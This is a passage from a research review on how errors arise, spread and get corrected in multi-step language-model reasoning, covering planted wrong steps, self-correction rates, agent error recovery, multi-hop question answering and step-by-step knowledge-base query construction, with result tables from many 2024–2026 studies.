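Three of the seven alterations were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the start of an unrelated line of thought. Two added noise, one with a Wikipedia paragraph and the other with random characters. The last two, a step written by another model and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far, should have been harmless.

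Most models recovered almost every time, though smaller models did worse and early alterations did more damage. In a further test on the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, starting 30 percent of the way through, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | Accuracy after five |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
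| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The outcome depended mainly on which model finished the reasoning. QwQ-32B reached the robust standard on 97 percent of problems when it continued reasoning begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model reached it on 67 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, compared with 65 percent on its own reasoning.

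Recovery usually began with a sentence such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. The share rose after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered it by removing many of the doubtful sentences. The models then continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration, although nobody had planted an error. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is a central part of recovery. Inaccurate paraphrases may explain part of the loss, since GPT-5.1 judged between 2 and 8 percent of a sample not equivalent to the original. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted wrong step improved robustness on the logic problems by less than one percentage point, while adding it after an unrelated line of thought improved robustness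 by 7 to 21 points.

Having to repair a wrong step also made the reasoning 9 to 32 percent longer in eight of the nine models, and nearly five times as long in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

These recovery rates are probably higher than a pipeline would achieve, because every model had already solved every problem and the correct reasoning before the planted step usually stayed in place. Cheng and colleagues used harder problems and whole failed attempts, and found larger losses.

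Recovery also looks worse on harder tasks and in models without special training in reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 model without such training, altered one step, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. They used problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

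| Test | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The last column covers only questions that Gemma originally answered correctly. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high, because human reviewers judged that the model had ignored the planted error in 40 percent of one group of these cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a reasoning model, followed planted errors less often across the tests.

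Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 percent of the variation their statistical model explains to the difficulty of the task, and 0.8 percent to the kind of error. Their results suggest that the kind of error can matter much more than that. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in 19 to 24 percent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic, logic and counting tasks, while altered numbers did so in 64.5 percent of cases on the arithmetic task.

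### When a deviation shrinks and when it grows

On GSM8K, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the planted error. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, describe mathematically when an error can stop mattering even if the model never points it out. They treat each step's output as a list of numbers and ask how much a later output changes when an earlier one shifts slightly. A matrix called the Jacobian, *J*, records these sensitivities. Its norm, ‖*J*‖, is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a small deviation.

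If each step depends only on the one before, a small deviation *e* is at most ‖*J*‖^*n* × *e* after *n* steps, where *J* is the Jacobian of a step. If the norm is 0.8, at most about 26 percent of the deviation remains after six steps, while a norm of 1.2 allows it to roughly triple.

The running-sum task has a norm of 1, exactly on the boundary between errors shrinking and growing, because an error in one total carries over unchanged to the next. In gradient descent, which approaches the lowest point of a function in small steps, errors can shrink because each step pulls a slightly wrong position back toward the same target. Li and colleagues prove that a small one-layer model can learn a gradient-descent task in a way that shrinks deviations, so longer chains end closer to the right answer. MD5 behaves like an extreme case of error growth, though the calculus doesn't strictly apply to flipped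 bits.

In a language model, every step can depend on all the earlier ones, so an error can reach a later step by many routes. Li and colleagues add up the routes from step *i* to step *t*:

ρ(*i*,*t*) = ‖*J*(*i*,*t*)‖ + Σ ‖*J*(*k*,*t*)‖ × ρ(*i*,*k*), summed over the steps *k* between *i* and *t*

Here *J*(*i*,*t*) is the direct sensitivity of step *t* to step *i*, and each norm is the largest over all inputs. If every norm equals *g*, the bound for two steps *n* apart is *g*(1 + *g*)^(*n*−1). With *g* = 0.5, this gives 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and about 3.8 after six. The bound grows even though every norm is below 1, because norms below 1 guarantee a shrinking bound only when each step depends on the previous one alone.

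Their theorem uses these totals to limit the harm from earlier errors. Let ε(*t*) be the model's largest error at step *t* when all the earlier steps are correct. The difference in final-step loss between a model that continues from its own steps and one that continues from correct steps is at most:

*C* × Σ ρ(*t*,*T*) ε(*t*) + a second-order term

*T* is the final step and *C* is a constant. Li and colleagues compared this limit with the losses of small models they had trained to carry out graph algorithms in up to six steps. Both rose steeply with the number of steps. The limit was about 8 times the true difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but between 100,000 and a million times too large for Llama and Gemma models of similar size. The limit can indicate whether errors are growing but can't predict accuracy.

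The analysis suggested training the model on fewer intermediate steps and rounding its weights coarsely during training, which tends to lower the norms. Ordinary training on every step gave 75.3 percent accuracy on the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, and the two remedies together raised it to 80.3 percent. Dropping steps makes each remaining one harder, so keeping a moderate number of steps often worked best. In *TAC-COT*, Do, Bae and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning of a model with 0.5 billion parameters with internal vectors, and its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 41.1 to 45.4 percent. They attribute the gain to a smaller build-up of errors, but the new model also had a different training objective, which could explain it.

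This theory fits multi-hop questions only loosely, because replacing Kevin Drew with Deadbeat Darling is not a small shift. But some hops can still give the right answer after an earlier mistake. For example, a system that confuses Horndean with the nearby town of Waterlooville will still conclude that the country is England.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

A planted error interrupts reasoning that the model was able to complete, but a model's own error may come from something it doesn't know or regularly gets wrong, which rereading is less likely to fix. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked for failures in reasoning that models had produced without interference. Where it found no failure, thinking and ordinary models both answered 96 to 99 percent of questions correctly. After a failure, thinking models reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary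 ones on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation. On the logic test LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often, but still only 24.5 percent of the time.

A model may also fail to correct a mistake it can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answer or solution either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's). A model that corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's message and 28 percent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

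Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. At least half of the examples in the ordinary training sets contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 percent. But when Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them. For these errors, lack of knowledge may be a larger obstacle than the blind spot.

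Models have quickly become better at finding mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4, from 2023, located the first wrong step in 17 to 62 percent of faulty solutions, depending on the task. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, located it in 64 to 92 percent.

A bad plan is more like a misreading of the question than a slip in arithmetic, so it would be useful to know whether models find misreadings harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that they do, based on three older models. When asked to check their wrong answers to school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent, Claude 3 Haiku 29 percent and the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat 17 percent. Li attributes DeepSeek's lower rate to stronger models making fewer calculation errors, so that most of their remaining errors are deeper. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek's figure is 5 corrections out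 of 30, the models labelled their own errors, and Li did not compare correction rates between the kinds of error. Li also reports that hints about where the error was hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of 30 with hints, compared with 5 without.

Agents that act on a computer get feedback after each action, which makes some mistakes easier to notice. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8 percent of errors without help on desktop and browser tasks, and 32.8 percent on a separate set of web tasks. The median repair took two or three steps. In the desktop and browser set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 percent and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent. Agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they had repaired every error, but only 18 percent when they had repaired some and 21 percent when they had repaired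 none. A single unrepaired error may be enough to make a task fail, though errors on easier tasks are probably also easier to repair.

Recovery is much rarer when the environment gives no sign that anything is wrong. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made while using tools, restored the situation just after each one and had other models take over. In one case, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the action had succeeded. Without help, the best of 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21 percent of the errors it faced. It recovered completely in 16 percent, meaning that it also finished the task and told the user, if there was one, about the error. With a description of the error and a repair plan, these figures rose to 43 and 27 percent. Telling models that they had inherited an error, or exactly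 where it was, made almost no difference for most of them.

The low rates partly reflect the choice of errors. Dokme and colleagues kept only errors that still needed repair, and they could demonstrate a fix for just 57 of the 129. In one of the three test environments, models working without help on errors with a known fix corrected actions on the wrong item in 8 of 48 runs, wrong values in 1 of 24, and unwanted changes elsewhere in 1 of 156. These runs cover only 19 different errors, four of which involved the wrong item. Acting on the wrong phone line is the mistake most like following the wrong bridge entity, since a search for Deadbeat Darling also returns a normal-looking result.

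## Where errors start and how far they travel in multi-hop questions

To find the hop where a chain first went wrong, researchers need the correct answer to every hop. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 test questions that include those answers. One question concerns the home country of the author of *Candida*. It asks which of that country's political parties dates from *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of different three-person committees that seven candidates can form. The steps are:

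1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven candidates can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party that dates from 1933, 35 years before 1968, is Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues started from the answers to two-hop MuSiQue questions and looked up related facts in a large database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned those facts into new single-hop questions, which the researchers joined to the original two-hop questions. Every four-hop question has at least one step that requires counting, comparison or arithmetic. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting 1,172 candidate questions, and 967 met the standard. The models have no search engine, so they must recall facts from memory.

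Each step has one right and three wrong options, and the last step's options are also the options for the whole question, which affects how far a mistake can spread. The options for the *Candida* question are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. A model that mistakes Shaw for a British citizen is still given a list of Irish parties and may pick the right one. A model that multiplies 7 by 6 and gets 42 committees arrives at 1926, the year that Fianna Fáil, one of the options, was founded.

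### Separating propagation from difficulty

Gu and colleagues scored each step in two ways. In independent evaluation, the model receives the correct answers to the earlier steps, while in chain evaluation it receives its own answers. For the last step of the *Candida* question, the model is given Ireland and 35 in the independent version, and whatever country and number it produced in the chain version. The chain scores leave out steps that don't depend on an earlier answer, such as the committee count.

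If the model's earlier answers are right, both versions give it the same task. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two error rates must come from chains in which an earlier answer was wrong:

chain error − independent error = *u* × (*w* − *e*)

Here *u* is the share of chains in which a wrong answer reaches the step, *w* is the error rate at that step in those chains, and *e* is the error rate on the same questions when the model has the right earlier answers.

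On average, models that answered without writing out their reasoning got step 4, the last step, wrong 33.0 percent of the time in the chain, 4.7 points more than the 28.3 percent in independent evaluation. About 86 percent of these errors (28.3 / 33.0) would therefore remain if every earlier answer were corrected. They come mostly from the difficulty of the step itself, which in the *Candida* question requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties.

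The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much an earlier wrong answer raises the chance of failing step 4. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the first three steps right 90.6, 88.3 and 87.5 percent of the time. If mistakes at different steps were independent, about 30 percent of its chains would contain one before step 4 (*u* = 0.30), and the increase would be about 16 points (4.7 / 0.30). Mistakes probably cluster on the same questions, which would make *u* smaller. With *u* = 0.20, the increase is about 24 points. In both cases, many early mistakes don't make the last step fail, although the harm would probably be larger without a list of options to help the model recover.

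These averages need some caution. Gu and colleagues also published step scores for 15 models without written reasoning. Those scores average 34.7 percent errors at step 4, so the 28.3 percent figure may come from a different set of models or runs.

Writing out the reasoning lowered the error rate at every step but did not remove the gap between chain and independent evaluation. The table shows five models that reasoned in writing, all of which have since been superseded. The score for each step assumes that the earlier answers were correct.

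| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product of the four | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 95.8% | 92.5% | 80.9% | 68.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.9% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 78.1% | 61.0% | 72.1% |

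Error rates were between 4 and 9 percent at the first three steps and between 19 and 22 percent at the last. The product column shows the final accuracy expected if errors at different steps were independent, using a separate *p* for each step. Every model scored 5 to 11 points above this baseline. Mistakes that cluster in the same questions would produce this gap, and so would wrong steps that leave the final answer unchanged. A model that can't work out the answer also has a one in four chance of guessing it. Shortcuts like those in HotpotQA may contribute, and *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also points to memorised associations.

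### Questions that fail although every step succeeds

Gu and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when it answered them separately. When a model got every step right, it answered the whole question correctly about 60 percent of the time without written reasoning and about 82 percent with it, a gain of 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each additional wrong step, and with three wrong steps written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

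Gu and colleagues call this pattern a knowledge floor, because reasoning helps a model combine facts it knows but can't supply the ones it lacks. The term fits loosely, since some steps are arithmetic and getting one wrong doesn't always mean that a fact is missing. Questions with several wrong steps are probably also harder in other ways.

The most useful questions for studying how errors start are those where the model could do every step separately. It still failed about 40 percent of these questions without written reasoning and about 18 percent with it. Since the model had the knowledge it needed, it either broke the question into the wrong steps or slipped on a step that it can do in isolation. Researchers have found similar failures to combine steps in chemistry questions.

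Planning errors and errors in individual steps need different fixes. To separate the two, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave models MuSiQue questions with different amounts of help. In one test, the models received the correct sub-questions and the paragraphs, and had to answer each sub-question and mark which ones depended on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.99 out of 1 on the dependencies but only 0.70 on the answers, and GPT-5 scored 0.98 and 0.47. Even with the correct plan and evidence in the prompt, the models identified how the steps fit together but lost many points on the steps themselves. Liu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which penalizes extra words. This may explain why GPT-5 scored below the much older Llama-3.1-70B, which got 0.63.

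In a harder test, the models received only the question and the paragraphs, and had to write the sub-questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 97 percent of the correct steps for two-hop questions and 92 percent for four-hop questions. Llama-3.1-70B produced 92 percent for two-hop questions but only 59 percent for four-hop questions, where its plans were about one step too short on average. Missing steps seem to mainly affect weaker models on longer questions. But the models could read the paragraphs before planning, so the test probably underestimates how often a parse-once pipeline plans badly.

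*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar way to separate planning errors from execution errors in mathematics. A model gets the problem alone, then a list of intermediate goals, and finally the correct answers to those goals as well. A model that succeeds once it has the goals lacked a plan, while one that also needs the answers had trouble carrying the plan out.

### False facts planted during a search

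A model that can search has chances to recover that Omanic doesn't provide. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested what happens when a step-by-step search picks up a false fact. They let GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 search for answers to HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, changed one fact in the passages retrieved at a chosen hop, and let the model continue.

| Hop with the false fact | Cases | Correct answer | Wrong answer repeating the false fact | Other wrong answer |
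|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

The greater harm apparently done by late errors may partly reflect harder questions, because the cases at hop 3 come only from MuSiQue, while those at hops 1 and 2 also include easier HotpotQA questions. A late error also leaves fewer searches in which to discover it. In a separate experiment, Pothuru and colleagues used only three-hop MuSiQue questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had already answered correctly. They removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added false or outdated claims. The model still reached the right answer in 82, 84 and 82 percent of cases after a fault at hops 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the position of the fault made no visible difference.

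One question asked for the president of a new country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" in the retrieved passages to "Chris Harrison". The model searched further, but never for Chris Harrison, and concluded that its sources didn't give the president's name. The false fact appeared in a later query in only 6 percent of cases with at least one later search. Errors that spread this way, as when Deadbeat Darling leads to the wrong bus station, were therefore rare in this experiment. However, a person's name in place of a country is easier to reject than a band with a similar name. The rest of the collection also remained correct, so another search could retrieve the true fact.

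Pothuru and colleagues then tested whether a language model could tell where an error began from the record of a finished search. They gave the model the full record and the correct answer, and asked it for the hop where the search first went wrong. It picked the hop with the planted fault in 25 to 43 percent of failed searches when the fault was a missing, irrelevant or misleading passage, and in 43 to 57 percent when it was an altered fact. Studies that look for the "first error" by reading finished searches may often misidentify the hop.

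Keeping an early answer can help or harm, depending on whether it was right. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) examines agents that choose a record in a business system and then act on it over several steps. When the researchers planted a wrong first choice, forcing the agents to keep it tripled wrong actions, from 907 to 2,746. Without planted errors, agents that were free to change their choice abandoned a correct one in 18 percent of the workflows where this could happen. A fixed plan that copies the answer to step 1 into later steps resembles the forced choice, because the later steps use that answer whether or not it is right.

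### The fact-grounding gap

The choice between a fixed plan and step-by-step search can only affect errors that depend on what the system searches for. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined how many failures do not depend on it. GPT-4.1-mini answered 2,417 MuSiQue questions by generating one sub-question at a time and retrieving three passages for each. At every hop, the researchers checked whether the system had retrieved the passage that MuSiQue marks as the source of the answer. A language model then judged whether the passages collected so far contained the fact needed for that hop. Its judgements agreed with human ones in 92 percent of 200 cases.

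| Result for the hop | Hops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure (right passage not found) | 1,962 | 30.7% |
| Extraction failure (right passage found, fact not available from it) | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Right passage found, fact present | 2,690 | 42.0% |

Extraction failures account for 47 percent of the failed hops. Mo and colleagues call them the fact-grounding gap, because the system has a passage on the right subject but no statement of the fact it needs. Such a hop counts as a success under a standard retrieval score.

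Despite their name, extraction failures seldom occurred because the model misread a passage. For each failure, the researchers searched the collection for every passage containing the expected answer. In 97.7 percent of cases on MuSiQue, none of those passages stated the required fact. A passage can mention both Trey Parker and *South Park*, for example, without giving Parker's place of birth.

The 47 percent also depends on how Mo and colleagues count. A stricter rule counts extraction failures only at hops where the system retrieved the right passage at that same hop. It gives 598 failures, about 9 percent of all hops and 18 percent of the hops that the judge found unanswerable. The judge was also somewhat strict. In 12 of its 16 disagreements with the human reviewers, it rejected passages that they considered sufficient.

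Mo and colleagues tried three changes to retrieval:

- Rephrasing the sub-question and adding three more passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points where the right passage had been missing.
- Retrieving 20 passages and using another model to pick the best three raised accuracy by 25.3 points in the same situation.
- Replacing the keyword search with Contriever, which compares passages by meaning, left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Extraction failures rose from 598 to 725 under the stricter rule.

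Searching again barely changed accuracy on extraction failures (−0.5 points). On three-hop questions, adding extra passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, but adding them only where a small classifier predicted a missing fact raised it by 2.1 points.

If the collection doesn't contain a fact, neither a better plan nor a better next query can retrieve it. Changing the query also doesn't help in the rarer case where the system retrieves the right passage but the model misreads it. Parse-once pipelines and step-by-step systems have the same problem on both kinds of hop, so a benchmark with many of these hops makes the two designs look more alike than they are.

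The designs can differ in their retrieval failures, which become more common later in the chain. The judge found the needed fact among the collected passages for 68.5 percent of first hops but 18.5 percent of fourth hops. Under the stricter rule, extraction failures stayed near 9 percent at every depth, so missing passages account for the decline. A wrong or missing bridge entity probably causes some of the retrieval failures.

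Some errors fit neither category. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that search, see a few plausible snippets and answer without opening any of the passages.

### What better search directions repair

An agent may miss a passage because the search engine can't find it with any query, or because the agent never searched for it properly. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the second problem by changing an agent's queries while keeping its search engine, document collection and language model (GPT-4o-mini) fixed. In one example, the question was who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The agent found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the passage naming his wife was in the collection.

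Wei and colleagues gave the agent a checklist of sub-questions. After an initial search, a language model writes the list, and each later search targets an item that is still open. The model marks an item as answered when it finds support, and can drop an item that new evidence contradicts. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the wrong answers broke down as follows:

| Reason for the wrong answer | Without checklist | With checklist |
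|---|---|---|
| Required passage missing | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Scoring disagreement | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Wrong answers with a missing passage fell by 148, but wrong answers overall fell by only 18. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent found more of the evidence but then failed to judge whether it was enough.

The categories exaggerate this shift. If the agent marked a checklist item as answered while a required passage was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. The agent without a checklist had no items to mark, so they counted the same failure as a missing passage. Some of the 148 cases may therefore have changed category without the agent finding anything new. The total is also uncertain, because the checklist agent's accuracy in the main results is 50.2 percent, which implies 498 wrong answers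 instead of 533.

The checklist raised final accuracy from 44.9 to 50.2 percent on MuSiQue and from 59.8 to 74.3 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent read about the same amount of text with and without it. Better directions can therefore fix some errors that look like search engine failures. But the size of the gain depends on the search engine. When Wei and colleagues used a different model to match queries to passages, the gain was still 13.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell to 0.5 points on MuSiQue.

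## Knowledge-base questions answered with one full query or one operation at a time

The gain from Wei and colleagues' checklist depended on the search engine, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad search direction or from the search itself. This is easier with a knowledge base, because a query returns exactly the entities that fit it, with no ranking by similarity. Facts are stored as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity). Most experiments in this field use Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge base that is now defunct. The part of Freebase that one common benchmark needs has 1.4 million entities and 6,102 kinds of relation, according to *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, 2024).

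Systems traditionally answer a question from such a collection in one of two ways. Semantic parsing translates the whole question into a logical form, a formal query that the knowledge base can execute. The other method starts from an entity named in the question and follows relations outward, one hop at a time. Several newer systems combine the two by building a logical form one operation at a time and executing each part as they go.

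*KBQA-R1* (2026) works through a two-hop question that asks which short stories share a character with *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good*. The first hop finds that Reggie Pepper appears in that story, and the second finds the other stories about Reggie Pepper. The logical form could be:

```
(AND book.short_story
     (JOIN book.short_story.characters
           (JOIN book.book_character.appears_in_stories m.09gs5j0)))
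```

This notation is called an S-expression, and software converts it into SPARQL, the query language that the database runs. The code `m.09gs5j0` is Freebase's identifier for *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good*. The query works from the inside out. The inner JOIN finds every character in the story, which is only Reggie Pepper. The outer JOIN finds the seven stories that have him as a character. AND keeps those in the short-story class, which includes all seven. One of them is the story in the question, so the correct answer is the other six.

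The query does not include Reggie Pepper's name, because the database finds the bridge entity itself. Kang and Li's main objection to early plans, that they rely on guesses about bridge entities, is therefore weaker here. The model instead has to guess the exact name and direction of each relation.

Three benchmarks recur in this research. WebQSP has 4,737 questions of one or two hops, taken from Google query logs. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) extends them to as many as four hops. About 45 percent of its questions are compositions, in which one hop depends on another, and 45 percent are conjunctions, in which the answer must meet two conditions. The rest are comparatives and superlatives. GrailQA has 64,331 questions and tests whether a system can handle relations, or combinations of relations, that were absent from its training.

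F1 on these benchmarks compares sets of answers instead of words. A system that returns all seven Reggie Pepper stories has a precision of 6/7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.92. Other papers report Hits@1, the share of questions on which the system's top answer is correct, and those scores are not comparable to F1 scores.

### What a full query has to get right

ChatKBQA, a 2024 system by Luo and colleagues, is a parse-once pipeline for knowledge bases. A language model trained for the task drafts the whole logical form. The system then looks up the draft's entities and relations in the knowledge base, corrects them and executes the result. The lookup can correct an approximate relation name, but it can't add a hop that is missing from the draft.

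The correction matters because a formal query is much less forgiving than a text search. A search for who "performed" or "recorded" *Darlings* will probably return similar passages, whereas *KBQA-R1* points out that a single typo or mismatched bracket can make a whole S-expression fail. The outcome depends on the mistake:

| Mistake in the Reggie Pepper query | Result |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | The query does not run |
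| `character_appearing` instead of `appears_in_stories` | The query runs but finds nothing |
| A real but wrong relation, such as the story's author | The query returns a believable list of the wrong stories |

As Chakraborty notes, a system cannot tell whether a logical form is even syntactically valid until it executes it. Execution exposes the first two mistakes, but an empty result does not show which hop caused it. The third mistake produces no warning. As in the example of following Deadbeat Darling to New York, every later operation works correctly on the wrong input.

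### Building the query in steps

A system that executes each operation as it goes can detect an empty result at the hop that caused it. *Interactive-KBQA* (Xiong, Bao and Zhao, 2024) gave a language model three tools for this. One finds entities by name. Another takes a partial query and a short description, such as "play in film", and returns the best-matching relations around the entities that the partial query finds. The third executes any SPARQL query. The model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and receives the result, and it determines when to stop.

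In its first thought, the Interactive-KBQA model plans by breaking the question into rough triples such as (Tom Hanks, act in, target movie), but it can depart from them later. A small classifier also predicts the question's type so that the prompt can include two worked examples of that type.

In *QueryAgent* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the model builds the query from a fixed set of functions, such as listing an entity's relations, adding a triple or counting results. After every step, a component called ERASER checks the results from the knowledge base, the error messages from the Python interpreter and the record of earlier steps for errors. If it finds one, it gives the model a hand-written guideline for that kind of error. The example question is how many key designers a computer designed by Tom Kilburn has. In the query, names with question marks are unknowns for the database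 to fill in.

| Model's action | Problem detected | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|
| Add (?designer, computer_designed, ?computer) | Neither end connects to the query so far | Add (tom_kilburn, computer_designed, ?computer) |
| List relations, without naming an entity | The function has no input | List the relations of ?computer |
| Add (?computer, computer_designer, ?designer) | The result is empty, and the relation is not among those just listed | Add (?computer, key_designer, ?designer) |

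The model then adds a count and executes the query. A one-pass system could have made the first and third mistakes too, but its only feedback would have been that the finished query failed.

KBQA-R1 restricts the model to six operations: follow a relation, intersect two sets, sort, compare, apply a time limit, and count. The software executes each operation and returns the entities it found. It also checks every relation name the model writes against the relations attached to the current entity. If the closest match scores at least 0.95, the software uses it. Between 0.3 and 0.95, it uses the match but shows the model the alternatives, and below 0.3 it rejects the operation and lists the neighbouring relations.

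On the Reggie Pepper question, the model wrote `character_appearing`. The software replaced it with `appears_in_stories` and returned Reggie Pepper, and the model continued from there. The software found the replacement by matching names, which ChatKBQA also does after drafting a full query. The advantage of working in steps is that the system can use the entity it has reached to determine which relations are possible next.

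A system that writes a query one operation at a time can still ruin it by executing nothing until the end. KBQA-o1, an earlier system by Luo and colleagues, showed its model only a restatement of the expression so far, not the entities it matched. On the same question, it followed a relation from the story, then started a second expression for the class of short stories and finished on that one. This discarded the hop it had already made, and it returned no answer.

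In *iQUEST* (Wang and Yu, 2025), a language model writes a new sub-question at every step instead of a formal query. One example asks for the official flower of the area in the North Pacific that Tropical Storm Fabio affected. The first sub-question is which area the storm affected. The system fetches the neighbours of the current entity, and a small neural network scores them against this sub-question, taking their own neighbours into account. The language model answers from the three highest-scoring entities and judges whether it has enough information. If not, it writes the next sub-question using all the earlier questions and answers.

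### The same model with and without intermediate results

Three of the papers allow a comparison between writing the whole query at once and building it in steps, using the same or a similar model for both. All scores are F1.

| Source and model | Benchmark | Whole query at once | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, trained models with 7 billion parameters | WebQSP | 34.1 | 43.6 |
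| | CWQ | 28.1 | 39.9 |
| *KBQA-R1*, Llama-3.1-8B | WebQSP | 63.2 | 83.4 |
| | GrailQA | 49.8 | 86.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo with one worked example | WebQSP | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| | GrailQA | 16.8 | 30.5 |

Building the query in steps does better in every comparison, but the models compared also differ in other ways. Xiong and colleagues trained their models on only 100 annotated questions from WebQSP and 200 from CWQ. The one-pass model had to write relation names without looking them up, after seeing only a small fraction of Freebase's thousands of relations. The interactive model could look them up, and it was trained on complete worked dialogues rather than only finished queries. Part of the 12-point gap on CWQ therefore comes from access to the knowledge base. A one-pass model given a list of likely relations before writing its query would be a better comparison.

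The ablation in *KBQA-R1* has a similar problem, because the one-turn version writes all its operations without seeing any intermediate entities and also loses the validation between steps. The paper also tested a version that kept the turns but removed the name check. On WebQSP it scored 64.1, barely above the one-turn version's 63.2, so checking names seems to matter about as much there as working in turns. On GrailQA it scored 67.1, well above the one-turn version's 49.8. Many GrailQA questions use relations or combinations that the model has not seen in training, and seeing intermediate results probably helps more with those.

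The last two rows of the table compare two older systems that Huang and colleagues reran. KB-BINDER writes whole queries, and the knowledge-base agent from the AgentBench test suite builds them in steps. Huang and colleagues use the agent to argue that step-by-step systems suffer from error propagation. Each of its steps relies strictly on the previous ones, and they found that it hallucinated in some way on 35 percent of the questions. On GrailQA, its score was only 57 percent of what the best one-pass systems achieved.

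However, those one-pass systems had far more help. KB-BINDER scored 50.8 on GrailQA with 40 worked examples and 56.6 on WebQSP with 100. It also executed about 3,300 candidate queries per GrailQA question, while the agent executed about seven. When each system had only one example, the agent did better on both benchmarks. The evidence shows that errors harm the agent, but it doesn't show that they harm it more than they would harm a system that writes the query once.

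### What step-by-step correction can and cannot catch

Adding ERASER to the AgentBench agent raised its F1 from 30.5 to 38.5 on GrailQA. In QueryAgent itself, the gain was larger:

| Feedback in QueryAgent | F1 on GrailQA |
|---|---|
| ERASER's guideline for the specific error | 60.5 |
| Worked examples of correction | 48.0 |
| The original error message | 43.7 |
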